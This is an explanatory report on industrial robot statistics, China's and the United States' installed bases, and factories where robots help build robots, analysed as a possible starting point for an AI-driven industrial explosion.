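# Installed Industrial Robots and Factory Automation as the Starting Point for Robots That Build Robots

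## Robots that build robots and what counts as the installed base

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves along several axes and welds, lifts, paints or assembles in a factory. People still plan its work, set up the line around it, do the jobs it handles badly and repair it. If AI and better robots took over all of these tasks, factories could build the machines for more factories without human labor, and physical output could compound. Such fast, compounding growth is usually called an industrial explosion, and whether it will happen is disputed. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* notes that most economists expect AI to bring at most a few percentage points of growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead infers from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

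Suppose two countries become able to automate factory work in the same year. Country A has several times as many factory robots, plus the firms that build them and the workers who keep them running. Country B has better AI. Does A's larger stock of robots give it a lasting lead, or does B overtake it within a few years? China, which installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, is closer to Country A. The United States is closer to Country B, since it has most of the world's AI computing hardware and most of the leading AI developers (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*).

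### How the loop works

Machines have long helped to make machines, but the world's stock of them grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes this to limited labour. A plant that buys a second row of presses needs a second crew, and past some point additional presses stand idle for lack of workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) start from the same limit in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, they add that only a small fraction of today's physical capital is used to make more physical capital.

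If production no longer needs human workers, machines dig ore and refine metal, and other machines cut, cast and wind the metal into gears, frames and motors. Robots assemble these parts into more robots and machine tools, and build the factories and power plants that the new machines need. Chip plants make the processors that control the machines and train better AI. Some of the output goes to people who want cars or houses. The rest goes into the next round of production, which is therefore larger. If AI also makes each machine a little more productive along the way, doubling the number of factories more than doubles output, and growth speeds up.

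Davidson and Hadshar expect machines across many factories to reproduce as a group, each making parts for machines that make parts for others. No single robot has to copy itself, and none could, because an arm cannot refine steel, etch a chip or grind a gear. A humanoid robot, for example, typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes between its motors and joints, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. The reducer plant needs grinding machines, the maker of grinding machines needs castings and motors, and all of them need electricity. Every sector supplies every other sector and itself. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* derives a limit on growth from this circularity, using each sector's payback time, the time its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything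 that went into it. The sector with the longest payback time caps the growth of the whole network, however many robots the other sectors have.

Robot arms already help to manufacture other robots, but people still organise the production. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) distinguishes "direct" growth, in which an outside system builds the machines, from "replicative" growth, in which the installed machines add to the capacity that builds more. Robot sales can rise steeply, and even in step with the number of robots already at work, purely because human firms invest and expand their supply chains, so a boom in orders does not prove that robots have begun to multiply themselves. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows twelve indicators of a shift to explosive growth and had found no decisive evidence of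 such a shift as of July 2026.

### Three stages, and why software moves first

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, none of them inevitable, since people may choose to stop.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. A worker carries a phone or other device with a camera and microphone, and an AI system monitors the work and gives advice in real time. It can also use the data to redesign the processes of a whole plant or coordinate many workers on a complicated project. This stage requires improvements only in AI's cognitive skills, so it can begin while robots are still clumsy. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it would bring a one-off increase in physical output of about tenfold, after which the limits of human bodies would constrain further gains.

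The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. People hand over work gradually, keeping the tasks at which they have a strong advantage until robots surpass them there too. Once machines can do every physical task, they can do all the physical work of making more machines. Many of the early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised forms would follow as factories no longer have to accommodate people. Davidson and Hadshar think the first autonomous robots may well specialise in making more robots, because that would be the most valuable thing they could do.

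The last stage, nanotechnology, rests on the observation that small things are quicker to build than large ones. Bacteria reproduce faster than bigger organisms, and a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in more material for its weight. This stage is the most speculative and the furthest from today's welding lines. A country's present factories would matter mainly by affecting how soon the country reached this stage.

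The physical loop should start later than the software loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems, because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than industry does and happens entirely on computers. AI research also produces documents and code to learn from, whereas data on physical work cost money to gather.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the physical loop to run more slowly, and they give two arguments. The first compares rates of improvement. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, compared with perhaps one to four years for robot technology. The robot figure relies on cost estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs, which had forecast falls of 15–20% a year and later put the recent fall at 40%. This argument is weak because robots would keep pace with chips at the fast end of the one-to-four-year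 range. The second argument, about delay, is stronger. A newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies at once, while building the first million units of a perfected humanoid would take years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a leading model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years.

The importance of an industrial lead depends on how far AI can progress through software improvements alone. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop only about even odds of producing accelerating progress by itself. If it does, they expect the United States to lead. If AI progress instead requires more chip factories, mines and power plants, they think China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part, because they combine industrial strength with permissive regulation.

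### Stock, flow and doubling time

Robot statistics include both a stock and a flow. The operational stock is the number of robots at work at the end of a year, and installations are the number that factories put to work during the year. The two need to be treated separately, as a small example shows.

Suppose a country has 1,000 robots that last ten years on average, so about 100 wear out each year, and people run a plant that makes 200 new ones a year. The stock grows by 100 in the first year. If output stays at 200, growth slows and the stock settles near 2,000, where robots wear out as fast as new ones arrive. If robots run the plant and its suppliers, so that output rises with the stock at 200 new robots a year for every 1,000 in use, the stock grows by a net 10% a year without leveling off. It doubles about every seven years (0.693 divided by the growth rate). At 400 new robots for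 every 1,000, a tenth of the stock still wears out each year, so net growth triples to 30% and the doubling time falls to a little over two years. Below 100 for every 1,000, the stock shrinks.

Zaccone and colleagues write the same balance as an equation for the robot-run part of production taken on its own:

da/dt = a · (r·e^(K·a) − d)

Here *a* is the stock of humanoid robots in billions, *r* is the number of new robots that each existing one helps to make in a year, and *d* is the fraction that wears out. *K* describes how output per robot changes as the stock grows. It is positive if a larger stock makes each robot more productive and negative if crowding or scarcity makes each one less productive. The loop amplifies itself only when r·e^(K·a) exceeds *d*. In the example above, *K* is zero, *r* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, so the condition is met.

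Real economies also use only part of their output for growth. In a hypothetical example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories could double their number in two years if they did nothing else. If three quarters of them build more factories, the number grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. With the same machines and AI, a country that reinvests more of its output grows faster.

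### Starting level, growth rate and start date

The installed base could set the level from which growth begins, the rate of growth, or the date at which the loop starts. Each of these has different consequences for a rival.

If Country A starts with 4,000 robots and Country B with 1,000, and both stocks grow at the same rate, A will always have four times as many robots and B will always be two doublings behind. That delay is 14 years if the stocks double every seven years and two years if they double every year, so the same head start puts A fewer years ahead when growth is faster.

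A larger base raises the starting level because a country can convert existing factories to making robots before it needs to build new ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect new factories to become the constraint only once there are more robots than the present capital stock could have produced. However, *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, which models the transition of the US economy sector by sector, finds that the economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal for fast growth. It also finds that each sector can expand only as far as its installed capacity and the competing demands of other sectors allow. The relevant starting level is therefore the capacity of the capital-goods sectors, which make the means of production. Total output and the number of robot arms are both poor measures of it.

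In one case, the starting stock of robots affects whether growth takes off, as well as when. If *r* is smaller than *d* but *K* is positive in the equation of Zaccone and colleagues, there is a critical stock below which a country's robots wear out faster than they can replace themselves and above which their number grows rapidly. Nobody has yet measured *K*, so this remains a theoretical possibility.

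Size has less influence on the growth rate. Once machines do all the work, the limit on growth is how quickly physical capital can reproduce itself, and two identical factories take as long to build two more as one takes to build one. Size can still help indirectly, through experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before they became cheap enough to double the growth rate, which favours the larger producer as long as rivals cannot copy what it learns. Construction speed also matters. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory could take six to nine months in China if cost were not a constraint, against two years or more in most Western countries. Better AI raises the growth rate directly by getting more out of each machine. If Country B's robots doubled every three and a half years and Country A's every seven, B would catch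 up after 14 years despite starting with a quarter as many.

The required growth rate also depends on when the loop starts. As a deliberately extreme test, Zaccone and colleagues ask what it would take for humanoid robots to equal the human population by 2050. With *K* at zero, robots would have to add a net 24% a year to their own stock, on top of ordinary manufacturing, if the loop began in 2030, 27% if it began in 2035 and 33% if it began in 2040. When the target is 2100 and all the uncertain inputs vary together, the required rate of robot-made production depends mainly on how long robots last, when the loop starts and the value of *K*, and much less on the size of the 2025 stock.

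That result has little bearing on the installed base, though it looks unfavorable for Country A. The model's stock is about 10,000 humanoids and excludes industrial arms. Existing factories and supply chains enter only through the forecast for ordinary manufacturing, which is set to reach an assumed number of robots in 2050, so a different figure for 2025 was unlikely to change much. The exercise does support the view that the start date matters, and a large base might bring that date forward. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up robot-making only after many capable ones are at work, and a country with the production lines and suppliers to deploy them in large numbers could reach that point sooner.

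Wartime conversions of car plants to military vehicle production suggest how much existing capacity can add at the start. Data on what each industry buys from the others constrain estimates of the growth rate. The most direct evidence for the start date comes from factories where robots already build robots, and from how many people those factories still need.

### The parts of the installed base

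The installed base includes the operational stock of robots, the automated lines in which they work, machine tools, suppliers and skilled workers. There is no reason to expect these to matter equally.

Robot arms are the easiest part to count, which is one reason they dominate the discussion. But an arm does little without the line around it. Denain and Rivière regard constructing the building as a smaller part of making a factory than fitting it out, which means installing and testing precision equipment, working out the process and preparing staff to run it. A working line therefore took months of effort that a rival with the same arms still in their crates would have to repeat.

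Machine tools are the lathes, mills and grinders that shape metal, including the metal in other machine tools. They are near the centre of the loop, but robot statistics don't count them. Suppliers can also matter more than their size suggests. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but Denain and Rivière find that high-precision reducers come closest to limiting the output of humanoids. A country that has many robot arms but imports its reducers therefore has only part of the loop. Denain and Rivière add that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers are in the same industrial clusters and can improve their designs faster than the more scattered Japanese incumbents.

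Skilled workers matter most in the early stage, when AI directs people doing physical work, and people will also have to help build the first advanced robots. The recordings an AI system needs to direct workers also show how to do the job, so skilled workers should become less important as automation advances, though their importance may not fall to zero.

The installed base usually doesn't include power plants and metalworks, but they may determine how useful the installed robots are. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Where that holds, another power station would do more for growth than another thousand robot arms.

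## Robot statistics and China's share of the installed base

Almost all figures on national robot stocks come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit body that represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers. Its yearbook, *World Robotics*, counts the industrial robots installed in each country every year and estimates how many are in use. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), about 5 million were in use at the end of 2025, and China installed more that year than all other countries combined. The size of China's lead depends on what the IFR counts as a robot, how long robots last, and whether the comparison uses stocks, yearly installations or a broader measure.

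### How the IFR counts robots

Most large robot makers report their sales directly to the IFR, by country, industry and task. National trade associations also send figures, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and to fill in for companies that do not report. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the data cover nearly all suppliers worldwide. China's association is legally allowed to pass on figures only for its members, so the count may miss robots from other Chinese makers unless those firms report to the IFR directly.

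The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is reprogrammable, adaptable to different jobs and able to move along at least three axes. It excludes single-purpose equipment, such as a loader that feeds one machine tool, a circuit-board assembly machine or an automated warehouse. Self-driving carts that move goods around a plant count as service robots, but an arm mounted on one counts as an industrial robot. A highly automated electronics plant may therefore have few industrial robots by the IFR's definition. The count also gives equal weight to a small arm that sorts phone parts and a large one that lifts car bodies.

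The yearly figures mix installations with shipments, because many suppliers know only when a robot left their factory. The robot may then sit in a warehouse, or with the system integrator (the company that builds the production line around it), until the following year. The resulting timing errors are small compared with the differences between countries.

The operational stock is less certain, because nobody counts the robots at work in most countries. Japan's association calculates its own figure. For every other country, the IFR assumes that a robot works for exactly 12 years, so the stock is the sum of the last 12 years' installations. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the true average was closer to 15 years, but Müller expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five. If all robots lasted five years, the world stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2.8 million instead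 of 5 million. Because China's robots are newer on average, a shorter life would increase its share, unless the short-lived models are concentrated there.

### The figures for 2025

The table combines the 2025 installations with the latest national stocks, which are for the end of 2024. Müller gives the stocks of China and Japan. The other three are calculated from each country's share of the world total, which Scheuter (2025) lists in *Foreword*, the preface to the same yearbook.

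| | Installations, 2025 | Change on 2024 | Share of world installations | Operational stock, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 100% | 4,664,000 |
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% | 2,027,000 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 6% | about 392,000 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% | 450,500 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% | about 392,000 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 4% | about 280,000 |

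China's stock of industrial robots was at most 2.38 million at the end of 2025. This figure is the 2024 stock plus 2025 installations, without subtracting the robots that reached the 12-year limit.

China had about five times as many robots as the United States in 2024 but installed about nine times as many in 2025. If both countries kept installing robots at the 2025 rate, the ratio of their stocks would rise towards nine, so the 2024 ratio understates the lead China is building.

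Factories worldwide installed about 129 robots in 2025 for every 1,000 in use at the start of the year. Roughly 40 dropped out of the count, so the stock grew by 9%. This growth was not self-sustaining, because people still ran robot production.

### What China's robots do and who makes them

The electrical and electronics industry is the largest buyer of robots in China, with 96,400 installed in 2025, or 27% of the total. The car industry installed 78,900, up 38%, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, up 44%, according to a China release from the IFR (2026). Demand in other industries is erratic. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that installations fell by 37% in food and drink, after an 86% rise the year before, and by 92% in textiles.

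The metal and machinery figure is the most relevant of these to an industrial explosion. The category covers steel and other basic metals, metal products, and industrial machinery including machine tools, so it overlaps closely with the capital-goods sectors. The 44% rise implies that China's metal and machinery firms installed about 55,000 robots in 2024. Müller counted 88,777 installations in that industry worldwide that year, so China's share was about 62%, compared with 54% of all robot installations.

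Chinese companies have only recently become the main suppliers of these robots. Their share of the home market stayed around 28% for about a decade and reached 47% in 2023, as The Robot Report noted from IFR data. In 2024 it rose to 57%, and Chinese makers outsold foreign ones at home for the first time, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). It slipped to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%, while Chinese suppliers' sales grew by 15%, to 195,000 robots.

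Foreign companies therefore still supplied about 159,000 robots to China in 2025, four times as many as the United States installed from all sources. The data are split by supplier, so they do not show how many of these robots came from foreign-owned plants inside China. Those plants could keep supplying robots during a trade conflict more easily than factories abroad could. The data also do not show who makes the parts in Chinese robots, including the reducers.

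China's official production statistics are much higher than the IFR's figures. The National Bureau of Statistics counted nearly 370,000 industrial robots made in the first half of 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline*. At that rate, China would have made more robots in the year than the IFR counted as newly installed worldwide. Exports cannot explain the gap, so the official figure probably includes machines that the IFR excludes. Comparing China's official production figure with the IFR's count of American installations would therefore greatly exaggerate China's lead.

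Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began about ten years ago. An earlier plan from the industry ministry aimed to make China a world leader in robot technology. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, places robotics "at the heart of its modern industrial system" and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR adds that the strategy emphasises technological self-reliance and modernising older industries.

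The dates support only part of Heffner's explanation. China became the largest robot market in 2013, about three years before the strategy began, so the strategy cannot have started the boom. The later rise of Chinese suppliers fits the dates better, but timing alone does not prove that the strategy caused it. The IFR also has an interest in the explanation because its members sell robots. Popa notes that Heffner is a vice president at the robot maker Teradyne Robotics, and the North American robotics association is asking Washington for a national strategy.

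The new plan aims to strengthen China in AI, where it is weaker than the United States. If Chinese AI research produces good software for controlling robots, China would have both the larger installed base and competitive AI for factory work. But the robot counts so far provide no evidence on whether the plan will succeed.

### Why robot density ranks countries differently

Robot density is the operational stock divided by the number of people employed in manufacturing, expressed per 10,000 employees. On this measure China ranks only 19th. IFR's *Roboterdichte*, the German text of its latest density release, gives these figures for 2025:

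| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

Singapore ranks second in robots per factory worker with a fairly small stock because it has few factory workers. China has by far the largest stock, but its enormous workforce lowers its number of robots per worker.

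Until recently the IFR ranked China much higher. *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, drew attention to the older figures. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave China 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, third in the world and ahead of Germany and Japan. The figure rose to 567 for 2024. In April 2026, the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put the 2024 figure at 166 and moved China to 22nd place.

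China's reported robot density fell because the IFR changed the number of workers it divided by, citing updated data from the National Bureau of Statistics. The estimate of China's stock was still about 2 million robots.

The blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, traces the error to the workforce figure. It divides China's 2023 stock of about 1.76 million robots by the published density of 470 per 10,000 employees and gets a workforce of about 37 million. IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024) records the IFR's president at the time using the same number. That number is close to the count in China's statistical yearbook of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies and rural firms. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees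 in firms of all kinds, plus 18 million self-employed. Dividing by 105 million gives a density of 167. The same check gives plausible workforces for the United States and Japan, so the mistake seems to have affected only China.

The blogger's figure of 167 for 2023 and the IFR's 166 for 2024 match closely partly by coincidence, because they cover different years. The 2024 stock and the IFR's density imply a workforce of about 122 million, which is near the census total including the self-employed. Excluding the self-employed would raise China's density by about 16%. That difference is modest compared with the earlier error of more than a factor of three, and China's density is below that of the United States either way.

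Other density figures also need careful interpretation. South Korea's robot density fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, although its factories had installed another 30,000 robots. The drop probably reflects revised data rather than a real decline, since Müller warns that employment figures arrive late and the IFR often has to estimate them at first.

The total stock of robots is a better guide than density to how much equipment a country could turn to making more machines. Density is a rough guide to how far robots have replaced people, and by that measure every country is still far from full automation. South Korea has about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, and China has one for every 52. China's low density means that people still do much of its factory work by hand, but also that it has more work left to automate. It is catching up quickly, with its density rising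 147% between 2020 and 2025.

### China and the United States on broader measures

The ratio between the two countries varies widely with the measure. The American figures by industry below come from a preliminary IFR release that put total US installations at 38,000, slightly below the final count.

| Measure | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational stock, 2024 | 2,027,000 | about 392,000 | 5.2 |
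| Installations, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |
| Installations in the car industry, 2025 | 78,900 | 13,500 | 5.8 |
| Installations in metal and machinery, 2025 | 78,700 | about 3,000 | about 26 |
| Installations in electrical and electronics, 2025 | 96,400 | about 3,000 | about 32 |
| Robot density, 2025 | 193 | 323 | 0.6 |

The ratio of 26 to 1 in metal and machinery seems too high. The release gives American numbers for four industries (cars, food, metal and machinery, electronics), which account for about 22,500 of the 38,000 robots. Some of the other 15,500 may have gone to metal and machinery firms without being counted under that industry. Even if all of them had, China would still have installed more than four times as many robots in that industry as the United States. China therefore leads in automating the capital-goods sectors, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

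Measures of output show a smaller gap between China and the United States. Manufacturing value added is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. At market exchange rates, China's is somewhat less than twice that of the United States. China's machine tool output is roughly three to four times as large by value. Both ratios tend to understate the difference in physical volume because many goods are cheaper in China.

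The United States has a higher robot density (more robots per worker) than China, but China has more than twice as many robots per dollar of manufacturing value added. American workers produce more value each, with fewer robots per dollar of that value, partly because they specialise in expensive products and partly because they use other kinds of equipment and software.

If the capacity of the capital-goods sectors sets the starting level, the machine-tool ratio is probably a better guide than the count of robot arms. China still leads on that measure, but by less than it does in robot installations. That ratio is also imperfect, because dollar value does not distinguish ordinary lathes from the high-precision grinders needed to make reducers.

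### How Japan lost its lead

Japan had the world's largest stock of industrial robots for decades, so its experience gives some evidence of whether a lead in robots lasts. In 2011 Japan installed about as many new robots as each of its four main rivals (China, the United States, Germany and South Korea), according to bne IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026). Two years later China was the largest market. By 2017 China was buying 138,000 robots a year, a third of world sales, according to CSIS's *China Industrial Robot Statistics*. Japan's annual installations peaked at 55,240 in 2018.

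In 2019 China had about 783,000 installed industrial robots and Japan about 355,000, according to IFR data reported in Process Online's *World robot utilisation up 12%*. Five years later China had 2,027,000 and Japan 450,500, so China's stock had grown from just over twice Japan's to four and a half times. Japan's stock grew by about 5% a year over that period, while China's grew by 21%. Japan's yearly installations have since fallen to 36,219, below those of the United States.

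Japan's larger stock of robots did not bring faster growth or keep China from overtaking it. Chinese suppliers held only about 28% of their home market for much of this period, so China overtook Japan largely with robots from foreign companies. Japan's strength in making robots did not prevent this and may even have helped, because a country that leads in a technology and sells it abroad also equips its rivals.

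This case is a limited guide to a future contest because people ran the factories throughout, and Japan's robots added to robot-making capacity only when firms chose to invest. Yearly installations also followed demand from car and electronics makers, and that demand grew much faster in China. In a self-sustaining loop, robots would do more of the work of expanding production, so a large stock might be harder to overtake.

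China overtook Japan because it had a larger and faster-growing manufacturing sector, and it did not need better robot software to do so. Japan's experience therefore shows that a lead in robots can disappear within a decade, but it does not directly support the idea that a country with better AI and a smaller industrial base would overtake the leader.

Japan also kept part of its advantage. In 2026, long after it had lost first place in using robots, the IFR still described it as the world's predominant robot-manufacturing country. Knowledge of how to make robots well may outlast a lead in the number installed, which would make a country's robot makers and their suppliers a more durable asset than its stock of robots.

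South Korea is a second example of a high level of automation not leading to growth. It has the highest robot density in the world, yet its installations have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Samantha Mou, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, who sees a general pattern in which mature markets with many robots per worker tend to grow slowly and markets with few grow fast. One would expect this if factories automate the easy tasks first and then run out of them. If each robot already made the next one easier to build and use, the markets with many robots would grow faster than those with few.

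### How far present growth is from annual doubling

The IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7.5% a year from the 2025 level. At that rate, yearly installations would take nearly ten years to double. If they instead doubled every year from 2025, factories would install about 9.6 million robots in 2029, twelve times the forecast.

The stock of robots is growing at 9% a year, which doubles it in about eight years. This is much slower than Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling. Doubling the 5 million robots now in use within a single year would take more than eight times as many installations as in 2025, even if none wore out.

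The IFR's forecast cannot show whether such a break will come, because it describes ordinary customer demand, based on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of robot makers, large users and trade associations. The IFR does expect AI to make robots more capable and easier to program, but only enough to keep demand rising steadily. Its forecast for 2025 was 575,000 robots, somewhat below the actual 603,000. Interact Analysis expects similar growth, with shipments rising by 6.7% a year until 2030.

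China's recent history is the best large-scale example of rapid growth in robot use. Its stock of robots grew 21% a year between 2019 and 2024, doubling about every three and a half years, while people built the lines and foreign firms supplied many of the robots. Growth then slowed to less than 18% in 2025, and the IFR expects Chinese installations to rise by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

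## Factories where robots already build robots

Robots have helped assemble other robots for more than twenty years. FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, small machine tools and the controllers that run them, launched its first fully automated line in 2001. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, citing CNN Money, reports that by 2003 FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month, with robots building about 50 others a day. No industrial explosion followed, because people still supplied much of what such a plant needs.

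### FANUC's plants in Japan

Fritz, Seiwert and Reimann (2018), in the German business magazine WirtschaftsWoche, describe robot arms at FANUC's main site that grip parts, fit them together and tighten screws around the clock under a few supervisors. The robots doing the building have a green band, because supervisors could otherwise hardly tell them from the robots being built. The site shipped 7,000 robots a month at the time. By 2021 FANUC was making about 8,000 a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. More than a quarter of the capacity was idle, so orders rather than the robots' speed limited output.

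FANUC does not need many people to build robots. The group had 10,113 employees as of March 2025, including 4,793 in the parent company (FANUC, 2026). If everyone in the parent company worked only on robots, the 2021 output would have taken about two and a half weeks of one person's work per robot. This estimate is rough because it includes many employees who make other products or work in research and sales, but leaves out subsidiaries and all suppliers.

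Visitors have mostly seen the emptiest halls. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, describes an open house where a busload of customers stared at a single worker with what looked like cleaning equipment. The month-long unmanned run is also the operator's own claim. *The last one turns off the lights*, published by the German industrial fair Hannover Messe, repeats the claim but adds that people still inspect the equipment regularly. It also says that a "dark" factory often moves its staff to quality control and process design instead of doing without them. At a Philips plant in the Netherlands, for example, more than 120 robots assemble and inspect electric shavers, and a small team makes the final checks.

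At FANUC's machining plant in Tsukuba, which opened in 2018, robots pick raw workpieces out of a bin with a magnet or a suction hand, and self-driving carts move them between stages. The plant has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots that load and unload them. After machining, a large robot holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the process as automated "from input to output", but lists visual inspection and screw inspection as problems still to solve. It also says that temperature control helps to prevent heatstroke, so people evidently work there.

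Robot factories need few robots of their own. Anderson reported that just over 2,700 were at work in FANUC's 20 factories in 2014. In 2018 FANUC was making 84,000 robots a year, or about 31 for each robot at work in 2014. The true ratio was probably lower, since FANUC is likely to have added robots in between. At 31 a year each, about 20,000 arms could assemble all 603,000 robots installed worldwide in 2025. That is 0.4% of the arms in use. If FANUC had tripled its own robots by 2018, the share would still be only slightly more than 1%.

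The United States has far more robot arms than it would need to assemble robots at China's present rate. So if China's installed base gives it an advantage in making robots, that advantage must come mostly from the parts, machine tools and people supporting the assembly line.

### KUKA and ABB in China

KUKA, a German robot maker that the Chinese appliance company Midea acquired in 2017, has one of China's largest robot plants in Shunde, Guangdong. Wang (2025) visited the plant for *Robots Build Robots at Kuka's Guangdong Facility, Producing One Every Half Hour* and watched a robot leave the line every 30 minutes. A single line running nonstop at that pace would make about 17,500 robots a year, so the plant's reported output of around 30,000 implies several lines or a faster pace at other times. KUKA's operations director made the modest claim that the interval could fall to 20 minutes if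 necessary. The director also told Wang that it could perhaps fall to one minute in the future, but this is only a hope.

The plant is close to its suppliers and customers, an advantage that robot counts don't measure. The director said that 80% to 90% of its parts come from southern China, and that the location had cut production costs by about a third and delivery times from two or three months to two or three weeks.

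The Swiss company ABB opened its $150 million Shanghai plant in December 2022. ABB calls the plant fully automated but also describes people working alongside the robots and sharing tasks with them. The robots drive screws, assemble parts and move materials. When it announced the plant, ABB also planned for its small YuMi robots to collaborate closely on many of the small-parts assembly tasks. *Big capacity expected for ABB robotics factory in Shanghai* (Cao, 2020) gives an expected capacity of 100,000 robots a year. That was a company forecast from two years before the opening, so it is weaker evidence than Wang's half-hour count. ABB has more than 15,000 employees in China, but that figure covers all its businesses, so it is little help in estimating the labour in each robot.

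### Humanoid lines in Liuzhou and Foshan

The newest plants make humanoids. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started production at Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with a planned output of 10,000 humanoids a year and one leaving the line every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 eight-hour shifts, so the two figures are consistent only if the line runs part of the time. Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that both are design figures for a plant that has just opened, and that ten minutes is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one.

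The humanoids' known jobs at the plant are narrower than UBTECH suggests when it promotes the plant as robots building robots. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* describes UBTECH's Cruzr models unloading parts, stacking them on pallets and carrying them around the halls. In final assembly they work with self-driving carts, remote manipulators and collaborative arms. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests. People also work on the line, and Mixnews reports that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do by themselves.

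A second line, in Foshan, Guangdong, belongs to a joint venture between the humanoid maker Leju and the machinery company Dongfang Precision. The line has 24 assembly steps and 77 tests, and it produces a humanoid every 30 minutes, over 50% more efficiently than manual assembly, according to 康's report for China's Securities Times, *人形机器人产线全速开动 量产元年迎商业化大考*. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing the robots, so some of the checking still involves people.

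The Foshan line has the same difficulty FANUC had in 2021, but more severely. The joint venture had signed orders worth about 35 million yuan and earned 1.9 million yuan by February 2026, and a manager expected it to make fewer than 10,000 robots that year. Ζώταλη (2026), in *Κίνα*, reports a count by MERICS, a German research institute on China, of about 12,800 Chinese humanoids in 2025. Either plant would come close to that total at full capacity. Chinese firms have built assembly lines ahead of demand, and buyers are waiting for humanoids that are worth their price.

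### Closure: following one arm back to its parts

A 1980 NASA summer study, published in 1982 as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, examined what a factory on the Moon would need to copy itself. Its central concept was closure. A fully closed system can make all its parts and carry out every step of its own construction. This requires closure in matter, energy and information, so the system must also supply all its power and provide all the instructions and control. A partly closed factory can still grow, but only as fast as someone sends it the missing items. The study projected that a lunar factory would import small, difficult parts such as microchips and bearings.

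Raising closure, the share of each new robot that the system makes itself, lets the same imports support more robots. At 90% closure, the other 10% of each robot has to be imported. Raising closure to 95% halves that requirement, so the same imports support twice as many robots. At 99%, they support ten times as many as at 90%. The last few percentage points therefore matter more than the first fifty, and they usually represent the parts that are hardest to make.

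FANUC is a good test because it makes so much in-house. The table traces the production of one of its arms backwards, mainly using the list of automated steps in FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*.

| Stage | What machines do | Where people or outside suppliers come in |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | Robots fit parts, tighten screws and carry out tests | In 2018 a worker fastened the wire harness |
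| Reducer | FANUC lists no reducer plant | Outside suppliers, most likely |
| Motor | Robots load the lathes, handle pressed parts, assemble and test | Magnets, copper and steel come from elsewhere |
| Castings and machined parts | Robots cast and trim motor parts; unmanned cells cut robot parts | Visual and screw inspection |
| Controller and chips | Robots build servo amplifiers and help to make controller cabinets | FANUC lists no chip plant |
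| Machine tools | Robots assemble the tool changers | Workers assemble spindles and heavy units with help from robots |

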